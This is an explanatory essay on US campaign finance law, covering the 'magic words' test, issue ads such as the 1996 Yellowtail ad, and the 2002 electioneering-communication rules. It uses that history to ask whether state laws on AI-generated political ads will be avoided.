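# Why AI content rules tied to categories such as "political advertisement" invite circumvention: the evidence from campaign finance law

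## How a rule decides which speech it covers, and how speakers step outside it

In United States election law, legislatures define categories such as "political advertisement" or "political committee" and attach duties to whatever fits the definition, rather than regulating political speech as a whole. Campaign finance law, which governs who may pay for election messages and what they must disclose, has worked this way since the 1970s. Lawmakers are now writing similar AI rules. By June 2026 more than 30 states had passed laws on AI-generated media that apply to political ads, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. One objection to these laws is that sponsors will design ads that fall outside the definitions, as sponsors of campaign ads did for decades.

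In 1996, a sponsor had to change very little in an ad to avoid federal campaign spending rules. A few days before that year's congressional election in Montana, an out-of-state nonprofit corporation paid for an ad that accused the candidate Bill Yellowtail of hitting his wife and missing child support payments. It closed with "Call Bill Yellowtail. Tell him to support family values." If the last line had been "Vote against Bill Yellowtail", few viewers would have come away with a different impression of him, but federal law would have barred the corporation from paying for the ad out of its own funds. The Supreme Court had held in 1976 that the spending rules covered outside groups only when they used explicit words of that kind. As Potter and Jowers (2003) explain in *Issue and Express Advocacy*, a sponsor who left those words out could spend corporate or union money without limit and without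 disclosing its source. Lawyers call speech with the explicit words express advocacy. An ad that discusses an issue without them, often naming a candidate, is an issue ad.

### Triggers

The fact that brings speech under a rule is the rule's trigger. A category-scoped rule is one whose trigger is a formal category, meaning that an official can usually check whether a message fits without judging what it does to its audience. Six kinds of trigger turn up in election law:

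- Wording. Under the 1976 test, the ad had to contain something like "vote for" or "defeat".
- Speaker. California's AB 2355 requires an AI disclaimer on ads from political committees, as WashU Law's *Political Media* notes.
- Date. Most of the states that require disclaimers on AI-generated campaign material do so only in the 90 days before an election, according to MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content*.
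- Medium. A federal category from 2002, the "electioneering communication", takes in broadcast, cable and satellite ads but not newspapers or leaflets.
- Subject. The same federal category takes in only ads that refer to a clearly identified candidate for federal office.
- Technique. An AI law applies only if somebody used AI to make or alter the content.

Most rules combine several of these. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Express Advocacy*, an ad counts as an electioneering communication only if it uses one of the listed media, refers to a federal candidate, targets that candidate's electorate, and runs within 60 days of a general election or 30 days of a primary. A sponsor can avoid the rule by failing any one condition, for example by running the ad 61 days before a general election, printing it on a leaflet, or dropping the candidate's name. Each condition a legislature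 adds narrows the rule, which tends to help in court, but it also gives sponsors another way to avoid it.

Some rules have triggers that are not formal, such as intent. Minnesota bans unauthorized deepfakes of candidates when the person who circulates them intends to injure the candidate or influence the election, and no one can establish that intent by checking a calendar or a list of registered committees.

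### Avoidance, violation and coverage gaps

There are several different reasons an ad may run without the disclosures a reformer would like, and writers on this subject often conflate them.

Avoidance means lawfully changing a message or its sponsor so that the message does not trigger the rule. The Yellowtail ad is the standard example. *Rule Porousness and the Design of Legal Directives* (2008), a student note in the *Harvard Law Review*, uses "avoision" for conduct like this, which defeats a rule's purpose without breaking the rule.

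A speaker violates a rule by breaking it when it applies. A week before the 1980 presidential election, Harvey Furgatch ran a full-page newspaper ad against President Carter under the headline "Don't let him do it" and did not report the spending. A federal appeals court held that the ad was express advocacy even though it contained none of the listed phrases, so Furgatch had been required to report the spending.

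A coverage gap is speech that a rule never covered, so speakers did not have to do anything to avoid the rule. Texas's law against election deepfakes covers only state-level races. Digital Watch's *Deepfakes in campaign ads expose limits of Texas election law* reports that the state's US Senate race featured several AI-generated ads, all outside the law. Their sponsors may not have considered the law at all.

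Showing avoidance requires evidence that the rule changed what sponsors did, such as a shift in behavior after the law took effect or an ad with a feature that makes little sense except as a way around the definition. Unlabeled AI content is not enough. Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026), in *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, collected material from the campaigns of 12,977 candidates between 2023 and 2025 and ran detection software on it. They then checked by hand 505 posts on X with images that the software had flagged as AI, and found no labels. This result has at least three possible explanations other than avoidance. State laws mostly target "materially deceptive" content, so a harmless AI illustration needs no label (a coverage gap). Some of the images may have been deceptive and subject to a labeling law (a violation). And some may not be AI at all, since in a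 validation test the detector wrongly flagged about 5% of images, not far below the 6.1% that it flagged in the campaigns' posts.

Enforcement also affects whether sponsors try to avoid a rule. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), the civil regulator of federal campaign finance, has six seats and needs four members to issue rules or approve enforcement actions. It lost that quorum in spring 2025 and was still without one 19 months later, on December 7, 2026, when the Senate was about to vote on two nominees who would restore it. Greenwood (2026), in *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*, counted more than 300 enforcement matters waiting, about a third of them close to the five-year limit for seeking civil penalties. The law stayed in force, as Garrett (2025) points out in a report for the Congressional Research Service, and the Justice Department could still bring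 criminal cases. But a sponsor who doubts that any penalty will come has less reason to look for a way around the rules. An election season with few workarounds might therefore mean that the rules were sound, or that sponsors didn't expect to be penalized for breaking them. State AI laws are less affected by this problem, because in most states the candidate whom a deepfake depicts can sue the ad's sponsor directly.

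### The argument in five premises

The case that sponsors will avoid AI content laws runs as follows.

1. A sponsor can leave a formal category cheaply, without changing what the audience takes away.
2. Sponsors gain enough from leaving to bother.
3. Speakers or channels outside the category are available.
4. AI content laws use the same kinds of trigger as campaign finance law.

So sponsors will avoid AI content laws in the same way, and lawmakers should instead write function-based rules, which apply when a message as a whole works as an appeal to vote a certain way, or effects-based rules, which apply when a message deceives people or causes or risks a stated harm. That last step needs one more premise:

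5. Legislatures can draw such rules constitutionally, and officials can apply them predictably.

Premises 1 and 2 are essentially claims about costs. On the usual economic account, people obey a rule when the expected penalty for breaking it outweighs the gain. A sponsor can also avoid the rule by changing the message so that the rule no longer applies. Let *c* be the cost of complying, *e* the cost of changing the message, *p* the probability of punishment and *s* its size. A sponsor who cares only about cost will choose avoidance when *e* is smaller than both *c* and *p* × *s*. Regulatory arbitrage in finance is similar. *The Law of Two Prices* (Partnoy, 2019) describes it as targeting the gap between a transaction's economic substance and its legal treatment.

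For the Yellowtail ad, *e* was close to nothing, because the sponsor only needed a different last line. Some other triggers have a higher *e*. To escape a date window, for example, a sponsor must air the ad earlier, when fewer voters are paying attention.

The burden *c* differs even more. Under campaign finance law, sponsors risked losing corporate and union money and having their donors exposed, and Ansari (2016), in *Judicial Standards for the Anti Circumvention Rationale in Campaign Finance*, is surely right that the incentives to maneuver around such rules are strong. An AI label adds a line of text and may make the ad less persuasive. If that effect is small, most sponsors will add the label. Premise 2 is therefore the hardest to carry over from campaign finance to AI, and only evidence about how labels affect viewers and sponsors can settle it.

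Support for premise 3 comes mainly from Issacharoff and Karlan (1999), who argued in *The Hydraulics of Campaign Finance Reform* that political money, like water, "has to go somewhere". They reasoned that if spending really does decide elections, as reformers believe, then people with money will keep looking for ways to spend it whatever the rules are. When a limit on contributions blocks one way, they will find another. It is less clear that a label blocks any spending, because the sponsor can still spend every dollar on the same ad with a notice on it.

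Premise 4 is partly true. The date windows in AI laws closely resemble those in federal campaign finance law. But Gueorguieva and colleagues found that the state labeling laws apply to all individuals and organizations, including the general public. That would prevent people from avoiding the rules by having someone else speak, which was the most important way around campaign finance law. The labeling laws also mostly depend on whether content is "materially deceptive", which is already a judgment about its effect.

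*Rule Porousness and the Design of Legal Directives* argues that some lawbreaking can be tolerable, because the people who get past a rule may be the ones whose conduct does the least damage. The same can be true when sponsors avoid a rule lawfully. If a rule covering the 90 days before an election leads a sponsor to release a fake video 100 days before it instead, the candidate has more than three months to rebut the video, and the rule has arguably done some good.

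### What the Constitution asks of these rules

Premise 5 depends on the First Amendment, which bars federal and state governments from abridging the freedom of speech. It protects political speech most strongly, including a good deal of false political speech. *The Disintegration of Free Speech* (2026) argues that existing doctrine still protects AI-generated political misinformation because it fits none of the established exceptions, such as obscenity or fighting words. A legislature can still regulate protected speech, but it has to justify the law in court, and how hard that is depends on the standard the judges apply.

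Courts apply strict scrutiny to bans on political speech, so the government must prove that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. They usually apply exacting scrutiny to campaign finance disclosure rules, which must be substantially related to a sufficiently important government interest and fit that interest reasonably closely.

Courts also look for particular defects in how a law draws its line.

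A law is overbroad if it restricts a substantial amount of protected speech along with the speech the government may regulate. A court can strike down the whole law for overbreadth, even if the government could have punished the challenger's speech under a narrower law.

A law is vague when speakers cannot predict what it covers. Cautious people then say less than they are entitled to, and officials gain room to choose whom they pursue. These concerns drove the 1976 decision, which involved criminal penalties. The Court warned that a standard based on the speaker's purpose or the listener's understanding would chill political debate. Function-based and effects-based rules are open to the same objection.

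A law is underinclusive when it leaves out speech that does the same harm as the speech it covers. Legislatures may address a problem piece by piece, so a gap does not always invalidate a law. But a large gap can persuade a court that the government's stated reason is not the real one, or not a compelling one.

Fixing one of these defects tends to worsen the other. A list of forbidden phrases is about as clear as a law can be, but it doesn't cover the Yellowtail ad. A ban on ads that "influence" elections would cover that ad, along with many ordinary statements about politicians. Sunstein (1995), in *Problems with Rules*, treats this as a general difficulty of law, in which both rules and rulelessness create dilemmas.

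### Six test ads

Six invented ads show what each kind of rule would cover. Each ad attributes the same made-up quote to a fictional Senator Lee, who is running for re-election.

- Ad A: Her opponent's campaign airs an AI video of Lee speaking the quote, 20 days before the vote. It ends "Vote against Lee".
- Ad B: A nonprofit airs the video on the same day, with the ending "Call Senator Lee".
- Ad C: The nonprofit airs its version 100 days before the vote.
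- Ad D: An unpaid supporter posts the video online, and the opponent's campaign reposts it.
- Ad E: A satirist posts an exaggerated version.
- Ad F: The campaign splices genuine recordings of Lee until she seems to say the quote. It uses no AI.

Ad A meets almost any trigger a legislature might choose. Ad B falls outside the 1976 wording test and any rule limited to candidates and political committees, but a law that covers all speakers in the last 90 days still covers it. Ad C falls outside that law too, but state date windows run from 30 to 120 days, so the longest would cover it. If Lee sits in the US Senate, the Texas law covers none of the six.

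Whether ads B and C are avoidance depends on facts that the ads do not reveal. If the campaign's donors moved their money to the nonprofit to escape a rule, both ads are avoidance. If the nonprofit wrote its own ad and always meant to run it in the summer, ad C falls in a coverage gap.

Ads D and E have a fairly close real counterpart. During the 2024 presidential race, Elon Musk shared on X a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign ad in which an AI version of her voice said she became the candidate because of her race and gender. *Before the Truth Puts on Its Shoes* (2025) uses the video to show how hard it is to regulate such material when the ad is also protected satire. Most states exempt satire from their AI laws, so someone has to decide whether a given clip qualifies. In Ad D, nobody bought airtime, so a rule about paid ads does not apply, and it is unclear whether a campaign that reposts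 a supporter's video becomes its speaker.

Ad F also has a precedent, from India's 2024 election. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a genuine recording of a senior minister's speech that was cut to reverse its meaning. The clip spread widely in late April 2024 and led to arrests, and making it took only the kind of editing people have done since videotape. A law that applies only to ads made with AI would cover ad A and miss ad F, though both would lead viewers to believe that Lee had said something she never said.

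## Issue ads: how sponsors avoided a rule based on wording, 1976 to 2002

The wording test that let the Yellowtail ad through was introduced to narrow a much broader law. Congress passed the Federal Election Campaign Act in 1971 and tightened it in 1974, after allegations that Richard Nixon's presidential campaigns had taken individual gifts of hundreds of thousands of dollars. The 1974 version barred individuals from giving a candidate more than $1,000 per election, and barred individuals and outside groups from spending more than $1,000 a year "relative to a clearly identified candidate". Anyone who spent more than $100 a year to influence a federal election had to file a statement with the new FEC. Violators faced fines or prison.

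### How the Court narrowed the law

Groups as politically different as the New York Civil Liberties Union and the American Conservative Union challenged the Act in *Buckley v. Valeo*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1976. The justices began with the phrase "relative to", which Congress had not defined. Under the $1,000 ceiling, placing a single quarter-page ad about a candidate in a major newspaper would be a federal crime, so speakers needed to know exactly which ads the ceiling covered.

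The justices first read "relative to" as "advocating the election or defeat of", which other words in the same section supported, but decided that this was still too vague. Candidates campaign on issues, and incumbents have records on them, so a speaker who attacks a policy can't be sure that listeners won't take it as a call to vote somebody out. The Court quoted its 1945 decision about a union organizer, in which it had warned that speakers have to "hedge and trim" when they are judged by how different listeners understand them.

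To solve this, the Court applied the ceiling only to ads that advocate a candidate's election or defeat "in express terms". Footnote 52 of the opinion gave eight examples: "vote for", "vote against", "elect", "defeat", "support", "reject", "cast your ballot for" and "Smith for Congress". Critics later called them the "magic words".

In the same opinion that narrowed the spending ceiling to cure its vagueness, the Court struck the ceiling down. The ceiling's defenders had argued that without it, donors would get around the $1,000 contribution limit by buying ads themselves. The justices answered that the narrowed ceiling could not prevent this, because sponsors could still buy ads that helped a candidate but avoided express advocacy. They wrote that expecting people who wanted influence to have much trouble designing such ads would "naively underestimate the ingenuity and resourcefulness"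 of those people.

The narrow reading outlived the ceiling because the Court also applied it to the reporting duty, this time out of a concern closer to overbreadth. The justices reasoned that when a spender is neither a candidate nor a political committee, the spending's connection to an election may be too remote to justify a compulsory filing. They upheld the duty only for express advocacy. They conceded that this left out a good deal of partisan speech, but thought voters would still learn something useful about who was backing whom.

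The justices also narrowed the definition of a political committee. Congress had based it only on dollars raised and spent, a definition that might have covered groups that only discussed issues. After *Buckley*, it covered only organizations that a candidate controls or whose major purpose is to elect candidates. There was reason to fear an overbroad law. As Potter and Jowers recount, Congress had also tried to make any organization that publicly mentioned a candidate's voting record disclose everyone who gave it more than $10. The appeals court struck down that clause before the case reached the justices.

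### What a sponsor gained by leaving out the phrases

In 1986, the Supreme Court extended the test to the long-standing ban on corporate and union spending in federal elections, to which it had not clearly applied before. The case concerned Massachusetts Citizens for Life, an anti-abortion group organized as a nonprofit corporation. In September 1978, weeks before the primaries, the group had printed more than 100,000 copies of a newsletter that normally went to 2,000 or 3,000 people. It carried the words "Vote Pro-Life" alongside the names and photographs of candidates who fit that description. The Court held that the ban on corporate spending applied only to express advocacy, but found that this newsletter met that standard because it amounted to an explicit directive to vote for the people pictured.

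A sponsor therefore had to avoid the eight phrases and any equivalent instruction, and lower courts disagreed about what was equivalent. The court in the Furgatch case took a fairly loose view, but by the late 1990s the stricter view was prevailing. In a 1999 case against the Christian Coalition, a federal judge held that the test "requires focus on the verbs" (quoted in the Federalist Society's *Free Speech and the Christian Coalition Case*) and that the verb must unmistakably tell the audience to take electoral action.

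For an outside group that planned its ad without a candidate's help, the last line could then settle all of the following.

| Rule in 1996 | Ad ends "Vote against Yellowtail" | Ad ends "Tell Yellowtail you don't approve" |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate or union treasury money | Generally barred | Allowed |
| Report of the spending to the FEC | Required | Not required |
| Sponsor disclaimer on the ad | Required | Not required |
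| Gifts to a sponsor whose major purpose is electing candidates | At most $5,000 a year per person, with donors reported | No limit, donors private |

The last row is the most contested, and it depends on the view that a group that buys only issue ads never makes the kind of "expenditure" that turns it into a political committee.

*Recasting the Issue Ad* (Pepper 1997) sorts the resulting law into three tiers. Spending that a sponsor coordinated with a candidate counted as a contribution and faced strict limits. Independent expenditures, meaning express advocacy without such coordination, had to be reported. Independent issue ads were unregulated, and even foreign agents could legally pay for them (Holman and McLoughlin 2002, *Buying Time*).

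### The growth of issue ads to 1996

Sponsors could have avoided the rule through careful wording from 1976, but they did not do so on a large scale until the 1990s. Potter and Jowers trace the change to the health insurance industry's "Harry and Louise" ads of 1993 and 1994, in which a couple at a breakfast table worried about President Clinton's health care bill. Pepper treats those ads as genuine issue ads, since they concerned a pending policy and no particular candidate or election. Political consultants still learned from them what unregulated advertising could do. A newer law's first few years may therefore understate how much sponsors will circumvent it, because they may need a successful example and some confidence about the courts before they copy a tactic.

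By 1996 both national parties were buying issue ads and paying for many of them with "soft money". The FEC let parties raise this money outside the federal limits, including from corporations and unions, provided that it was not meant to help specific federal candidates. A party could spend it on state races, turnout drives, or ads that attacked a federal candidate by name but avoided the phrases.

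The Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs investigated the 1996 elections and split along party lines. The Democratic minority's report, *Investigation of Illegal or Improper Activities* (Glenn, Levin and colleagues, 1998), estimated that parties and other groups spent more than $135 million on televised issue ads, almost 90 percent of which named specific candidates. The minority blamed recent court rulings that had confined the law to ads that used certain phrases, and concluded that much of what the parties did was within the letter of the law. The Republican majority, in the committee's report of the same title (1998), accused the President and his strategists of devising a legal theory that let them raise and spend $44 million above the limits for publicly funded presidential campaigns.

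Each side had an interest in exposing the other, so neither report gives a neutral count. But they agree that campaign strategists looked for and found seemingly lawful ways around the limits.

The minority gave a long chapter to Triad Management, a consulting firm that Carolyn Malenick ran for conservative donors. The senators could not question its leaders properly, because Triad's officers were among the witnesses who ignored subpoenas that the committee then failed to enforce. The Federal Election Commission learned more. According to its *General Counsel's Brief* (2001), Triad managed the advertising of two nonprofit corporations, Citizens for Reform and the Citizens for the Republic Education Fund. Citizens for Reform had no offices or employees, and it raised and spent no money until September 1996. In the weeks before the election it spent $1,412,313.55 on 19 advertising campaigns.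 Every one featured a federal candidate, and the group advertised only in districts where Triad had reviewed the Republican's campaign and recommended support.

Peter Flaherty, the group's president, testified that it consciously avoided express advocacy so that it would not have to report to the FEC. His testimony is direct evidence that a sponsor knew the rule and worded its ads to avoid it.

### The Yellowtail ad

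In late October 1996, Citizens for Reform spent $141,416 in Montana on two television ads and a phone bank. One ad, "Gold", attacked Bill Yellowtail's votes on taxes. The other, "Responsible", was the one about his wife and his child support payments, and it also mentioned his criminal record and a vote he cast against child support enforcement. The script in the FEC's files ends "Tell Bill Yellowtail you don't approve of his wrongful behavior." Potter and Jowers print a different last line, the one about family values, and the FEC's lawyers noted that the ad had more than one version. Neither ending contains an instruction to vote.

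The incidents were real and already public. High Country News (1996) had reported before the election that Yellowtail hit his wife in the 1970s and that by 1986 he had fallen $7,200 behind on child support. It also reported facts the ad left out, including that his former wife and their daughter supported his campaign.

The ad passed because its script didn't mention an election, a ballot, an opponent or Yellowtail's candidacy. Its only instruction was "tell", and telling a politician that you disapprove of him is not an electoral act. A judge would have found no evidence of an electoral purpose in the verbs, but a good deal in the circumstances. The ad aired days before the vote in a close House race, and it asked viewers to complain to a candidate about conduct from two decades earlier, which no phone call could change.

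The first complaint about the ad came from the campaign it stood to help, that of Yellowtail's Republican opponent, Rick Hill. Hill's campaign manager wrote to the FEC on October 31 that the ad expressly advocated Yellowtail's defeat and lacked the required disclaimer (Murphy, 1996). Hill had promised during the primaries not to revisit Yellowtail's personal history, and his campaign demanded that the group stop.

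The FEC's lawyers did not adopt Murphy's argument. They said in their brief that they were not claiming the ad was express advocacy, and argued that Hill's campaign had coordinated with Triad. Triad's consultant had visited the campaign in September and listed a "3rd party to 'expose' Yellowtail" among its needs. A Triad employee kept a chart of the issues that campaigns wanted outside ads to raise, and the Montana entry listed the same personal history that the ad later used. Hill's campaign denied asking for the ad. The consultant said the third party he had in mind was a women's group.

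The ads may have helped Hill. A poll in August had shown him behind by 44 to 35 percent, but ahead by 49 to 27 after respondents heard statements about both men's backgrounds and views. He won in November by 50 to 46. However, other things besides late ads can move a race by a few points, and the statements in the poll covered more than Yellowtail's past.

Three commissioners then voted to find that the two nonprofits had probably broken the law, two voted against and one abstained, which left the finding one vote short. In 2004 a federal court ruled that Triad itself had been a political committee in 1996, had failed to register, and had accepted more money than the law allowed, according to the Federal Election Commission's *FEC v. Malenick, et al*. Triad therefore broke the rules on how it raised money, while the ads avoided the rules on what a sponsor could say. Yellowtail had no public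 filing to consult, and a year after he lost, Time found him still trying to work out who had been behind the ad.

### The Buying Time studies

The Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute that favored tighter rules, conducted two studies called *Buying Time* to measure how common the practice was in the 1998 and 2000 elections.

The data came from the Campaign Media Analysis Group, a company that used satellite technology to detect commercials in the 75 largest media markets. Those markets contained more than 80 percent of American households. For each ad, the company produced a storyboard with the full script and a still image every four or five seconds. It also logged when and where the ad ran and estimated the cost. For 2000, students working under the political scientist Kenneth Goldstein at the University of Wisconsin coded 3,327 different ads. The 2,871 that concerned federal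 races aired more than 845,000 times.

Most of the coding questions were factual, such as whether the ad used one of the phrases or showed a candidate. But an important one asked for the coders' opinion on whether the ad's main purpose was to inform people or urge action on a bill or issue, or instead to build support for or opposition to a candidate. The researchers labeled ads that coders judged to have the second purpose "electioneering" and the rest "genuine" issue ads.

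Even candidates rarely used the phrases in their own ads, though they had no legal reason to avoid them, because campaign finance law covers a candidate's ad whatever it says. Only 4 percent of candidates' ads used one in 1998 and 9 percent in 2000, according to the Brennan Center's *Magic Words* (2000). The final report on 2000 put that year's figure at about 10 percent. The Brennan Center compared political ads with commercial ones, which rarely tell people to buy the product.

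Holman and McLoughlin report that 96 percent of the electioneering ads by outside groups and 98 percent of the party ads also lacked the phrases. These figures alone are weak evidence of avoidance, since the candidates, who had nothing to avoid, left the phrases out about 90 percent of the time. Most groups would probably have written much the same ads without the rule. The figures do show that the phrases were almost worthless to advertisers, so a sponsor gave up almost nothing by omitting them.

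The studies also found that spending on electioneering issue ads rose from about $30 million in 1998 to more than $200 million in 2000. This comparison exaggerates the growth, because the 1998 study covered only congressional general elections, while the 2000 study also covered primaries and the presidential race. In congressional contests alone, the parties' spending on such ads still rose from $20.5 million to $79 million. Groups' spending in congressional general elections rose from $10 million to more than $32 million. Coders judged all the party issue ads to be electioneering, along with 86 percent of the group issue ads that aired in the 60 days before the general election.

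### The dispute over the coders and the denominator

Reformers used the studies to support a 2002 Act that replaced the wording test for some broadcast ads, and the studies became evidence in *McConnell v. FEC*, a challenge to the Act. James Gibson, a political scientist and an expert for the challengers, called the data "fundamentally flawed". He described the 1998 study as policy advocacy by people with strong ideological commitments, and objected that no academic press had reviewed it.

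Gibson's more substantial criticism was of the coding. Students had answered one question about each ad's purpose and another about its primary focus. They chose policy issues as the primary focus of a very large share of the ads they classed as trying to influence an election. He concluded that the purpose codes were unreliable.

Lupia (2002), in *Rebuttal Report of Dr. Arthur Lupia*, which the Brennan Center commissioned, accepted that overlap but denied that it was a contradiction, because an ad can concentrate on policy in order to win votes. This seems right. "Gold", for example, focused on taxes, and its sponsor ran it in a district where Triad wanted the Republican to win. Lupia also observed that the challengers could have had other people recode a sample of the storyboards cheaply and quickly, but had not done so. On ideology, he replied that scientists' convictions often lead them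 to a question without spoiling their answers, citing Francis Crick's work on DNA.

The dispute over the denominator was about how much genuine issue speech a rule based on dates would catch. Holman and McLoughlin calculated that if a rule had covered ads that named a candidate in the last 60 days, genuine issue ads would have made up less than 1 percent of the ads it reached. But the percentage can change greatly with the base. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule covers 1,000 ads, 10 of them genuine issue ads, and that only 40 genuine issue ads ran all year. Genuine issue ads are then 1 percent of the ads covered, but the rule covers a quarter of all genuine issue ads. Gibson insisted that only his choice of base was relevant for the 1998 study. Lupia thought that this was advocacy rather than science, and that the two sides had simply taken different views of which ads to count.

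Both ratios seem useful. A legislator may care most about whether a rule mainly covers the ads it targets, while a group that wants to discuss a real issue in October will want to know how likely the rule is to cover its ad.

Krasno (2002), who had co-written the first of the studies, filed a further rebuttal defending them in *McConnell v. FEC*. The Campaign Legal Center, which supports regulation, says the studies show that the public perceives issue ads as appeals for or against candidates. That goes beyond the evidence, because the coders were students who read storyboards and answered a researcher's questions, and nobody sampled the voters who saw the ads.

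None of this affects the finding about the phrases. Anyone can check whether an ad contains "vote for" by reading the script, and Lupia notes that Gibson's report did not contest the studies' findings on that point.

### Were the sponsors simply using their rights?

A defender of the sponsors can argue that they were doing what *Buckley* allowed. The Court anticipated this kind of spending and wrote that people who avoided express advocacy were "free to spend as much as they want to promote the candidate". It drew the line at explicit words so that speakers would not have to guess what was permitted.

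The defender can then object to the word "sham", which reformers applied to ads like the one against Yellowtail. The word implies that an ad must be about either an issue or an election, and that the sponsor is pretending about which. In *Buckley*, the Court assumed instead that the two are often inseparable. An ad may well be both an honest argument about taxes and an honest attempt to defeat someone who raised them. Many of the ads the coders classed as electioneering were mainly about policy, which supports the Court's view.

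Even the ad "Responsible" can be defended, because a candidate's record on domestic violence and child support bears on how he might legislate, and this candidate had voted on child support enforcement. His opponent had promised not to raise the subject. If outside groups had been barred from raising it in October, perhaps no one would have advertised about it.

The FEC's handling of Triad also shows what speakers face when officials look beyond an ad's wording. In *Statement of Reasons*, Commissioner Bradley Smith explained why he had voted against pursuing the two nonprofits. He read the law as not regulating payments for issue ads, even if the sponsor had coordinated with a candidate. He complained that the investigation had lasted six years and drawn in dozens of people and groups, most of whom the Commission eventually dismissed. He thought it had assumed that a group echoing a campaign's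 themes must have conspired with the campaign, when people who want the same candidate to win will naturally say similar things.

Much of this is persuasive, and it is compatible with the claim that sponsors avoided the rule. Avoidance is lawful by definition, and a person can have good reasons for it. Smith himself thought Triad had clearly tried to structure its activities to avoid becoming a political committee. It remains an open question whether such avoidance kept the government from regulating anything it was entitled to regulate.

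The defenders have a stronger case on spending limits than on reporting. *Buckley* protected even express advocacy from a cap when the spender acted independently. But the Court upheld reporting requirements for independent express advocacy because the reports help voters see who supports a candidate, and voters in Montana had the same use for that information whichever verb the ad ended with. Flaherty's testimony was about avoiding those reports. A defender can reply that donors have legitimate reasons to want privacy, and the Court recognized in *Buckley* that publicity can expose them to harassment. But it required groups seeking an exemption on that ground to offer some evidence of a threat, while a sponsor of issue ads could have the same privacy without offering any.

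In 2003, when the Court upheld the main parts of the 2002 Act, it concluded that the wording test was only its way of saving one badly drafted statute, not a constitutional boundary.

### Premise 1 and the first two test ads

For rules triggered by specific words, the record from 1976 to 2002 strongly supports premise 1, the claim that leaving a category takes little effort. Candidates' own advertising habits showed that the trigger phrases added little to an ad, so *e*, the burden of changing the message, was close to zero. Coders easily recognized appeals to vote in ads that lacked the phrases.

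However, *e* was so low for a reason specific to this trigger. The Court had picked out words that advertisers mostly didn't want to use, whereas they did want to advertise on television and in the last weeks of a campaign.

Ad A, in which the opponent's campaign airs the fake video of Senator Lee and ends with "Vote against Lee", contains one of the eight phrases. Cutting that line would not exempt the campaign's spending from the rules, because the Court treated candidates' own spending as election-related by definition. If the nonprofit ran ad A, however, the line would require it to report the spending. The line would also bar it from using its corporate funds, unless it qualified for the narrow exemption that courts gave to some purely ideological groups.

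Ad B, the nonprofit's version, ends with "Call Senator Lee" and passes the wording test. The nonprofit can pay for it with corporate money, in any amount, without reporting the spending or the donors to the FEC. The invented quote and synthetic video make no difference, because officials applying the test look for an instruction to vote and ad B has none. If they suspected that Lee's opponent had asked for the ad, they would have to prove it the way the FEC's lawyers tried to in Montana, with phone records, a consultant's notes and testimony from people with reason to claim they had forgotten.

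## Replacing the wording test with dates and media, 2002 to the present

Ads like the one against Bill Yellowtail convinced Congress that it could not regulate election advertising just by looking for an instruction to vote. The Bipartisan Campaign Reform Act of 2002, sponsored by Senators John McCain and Russ Feingold, kept the rules on express advocacy and added a second category, the electioneering communication. An ad qualifies based on where and when it runs, whom it mentions and how many people can receive it, so leaving out "vote against" does not keep an ad out of this category.

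The Act barred corporations and unions from paying for such ads out of their general funds. They had to pay through a political action committee (PAC), a separate fund that raises voluntary donations from people such as the organization's shareholders, managers or members. Other sponsors could buy the ads but had to report the spending and identify themselves on the air.

### The elements of the category

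The definition is in the U.S. Code's *Title 52—Voting and Elections*. The FEC's regulation adds the details, and eCFR's *Electioneering communication* reproduces that regulation as it stood in June 2026.

- Medium. The ad must run on broadcast, cable or satellite television or radio. Newspapers, billboards, mailings, phone calls, email and the internet don't count.
- Candidate. The ad must refer to a clearly identified candidate for federal office. A photograph or nickname is enough, and so is a phrase like "your Congressman" or "the incumbent".
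- Dates. The ad must run in the 60 days before a general election for the office the candidate seeks, or in the 30 days before a primary, caucus or nominating convention.
- Audience. If the candidate is running for the House or Senate, at least 50,000 people in the district or state must be able to receive the ad. An ad about a Wisconsin senator that airs only in Florida is outside the category.
- Cost. A sponsor has to report only after spending more than $10,000 in a calendar year on making and airing such ads. It then has 24 hours to file.

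The report identifies the sponsor, anyone who controls it, the candidates and the elections. Under the statute, it also lists everyone who has given the sponsor $1,000 or more since the start of the previous calendar year. A sponsor can shorten that list by paying from a separate bank account that holds only gifts from individuals for these ads.

The sponsor must also put its name on the ad. According to the FEC's *Making electioneering communications*, a television ad needs a spoken statement of who is responsible for it and a written one that stays on screen for at least four seconds and takes up at least 4 percent of the picture's height.

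Congress closed one workaround in advance by counting a signed contract as spending. Otherwise, a sponsor could have paid a deposit of less than $10,000 before the election and the balance afterward, and voters would not have learned who paid for the ad until after they had voted.

The definition leaves out news stories, editorials and candidate debates. It also leaves out any ad that counts as an independent expenditure, presumably so that sponsors don't have to report the same ad twice. In 2012 that exclusion let sponsors avoid the category.

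### Why Congress did not write a rule about purpose

Reformers objected to issue ads because sponsors used them to win elections, but a rule based on that purpose would have run into the vagueness objection from *Buckley*. Congress wanted a rule as predictable as the wording test but harder to get around, so it chose facts that a sponsor can check before buying airtime. Under FEC rules, a sponsor unsure whether a station reaches the required 50,000 people can look up its reach on the website of the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses broadcasters, and a listing below that number is a complete defense.

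These facts served as proxies for an ad's purpose. Studies such as *Buying Time* had suggested that most television ads naming a candidate shortly before an election were meant to influence the result.

The plan was legally risky. The Brennan Center's *Campaign Advertising and Issue Advocacy* (2008) recounts that federal courts had already struck down similar state rules, including a 30-day window in Vermont and a 45-day window in Michigan. Congress therefore included a second definition, to take effect only if the courts rejected the first. It covered broadcast ads that promote or attack a candidate and that viewers could not plausibly take as anything but "an exhortation to vote" a particular way. Applying it would have required a judgment about an ad's meaning, with no reference to dates or audience size. The second definition has never come into use, because the Supreme Court upheld the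 first.

### What the Supreme Court left standing

The U.S. Supreme Court ruled on the first challenge in *McConnell v. Federal Election Comm'n* (2003). The majority concluded that the Constitution did not limit Congress to regulating express advocacy. It also found that the new category had none of the vagueness that troubled the Court in 1976, because its elements were "both easily understood and objectively determinable".

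The challengers also argued that the category was overbroad because it would cover real discussion of issues. The Court replied that the vast majority of ads in the two windows had an electoral purpose, and that a corporation with a genuine issue to discuss could pay through a PAC or avoid naming a candidate. Avoiding a name can be hard, since an organization that wants viewers to lobby the House about a bill can't even tell them to call "your Congressman".

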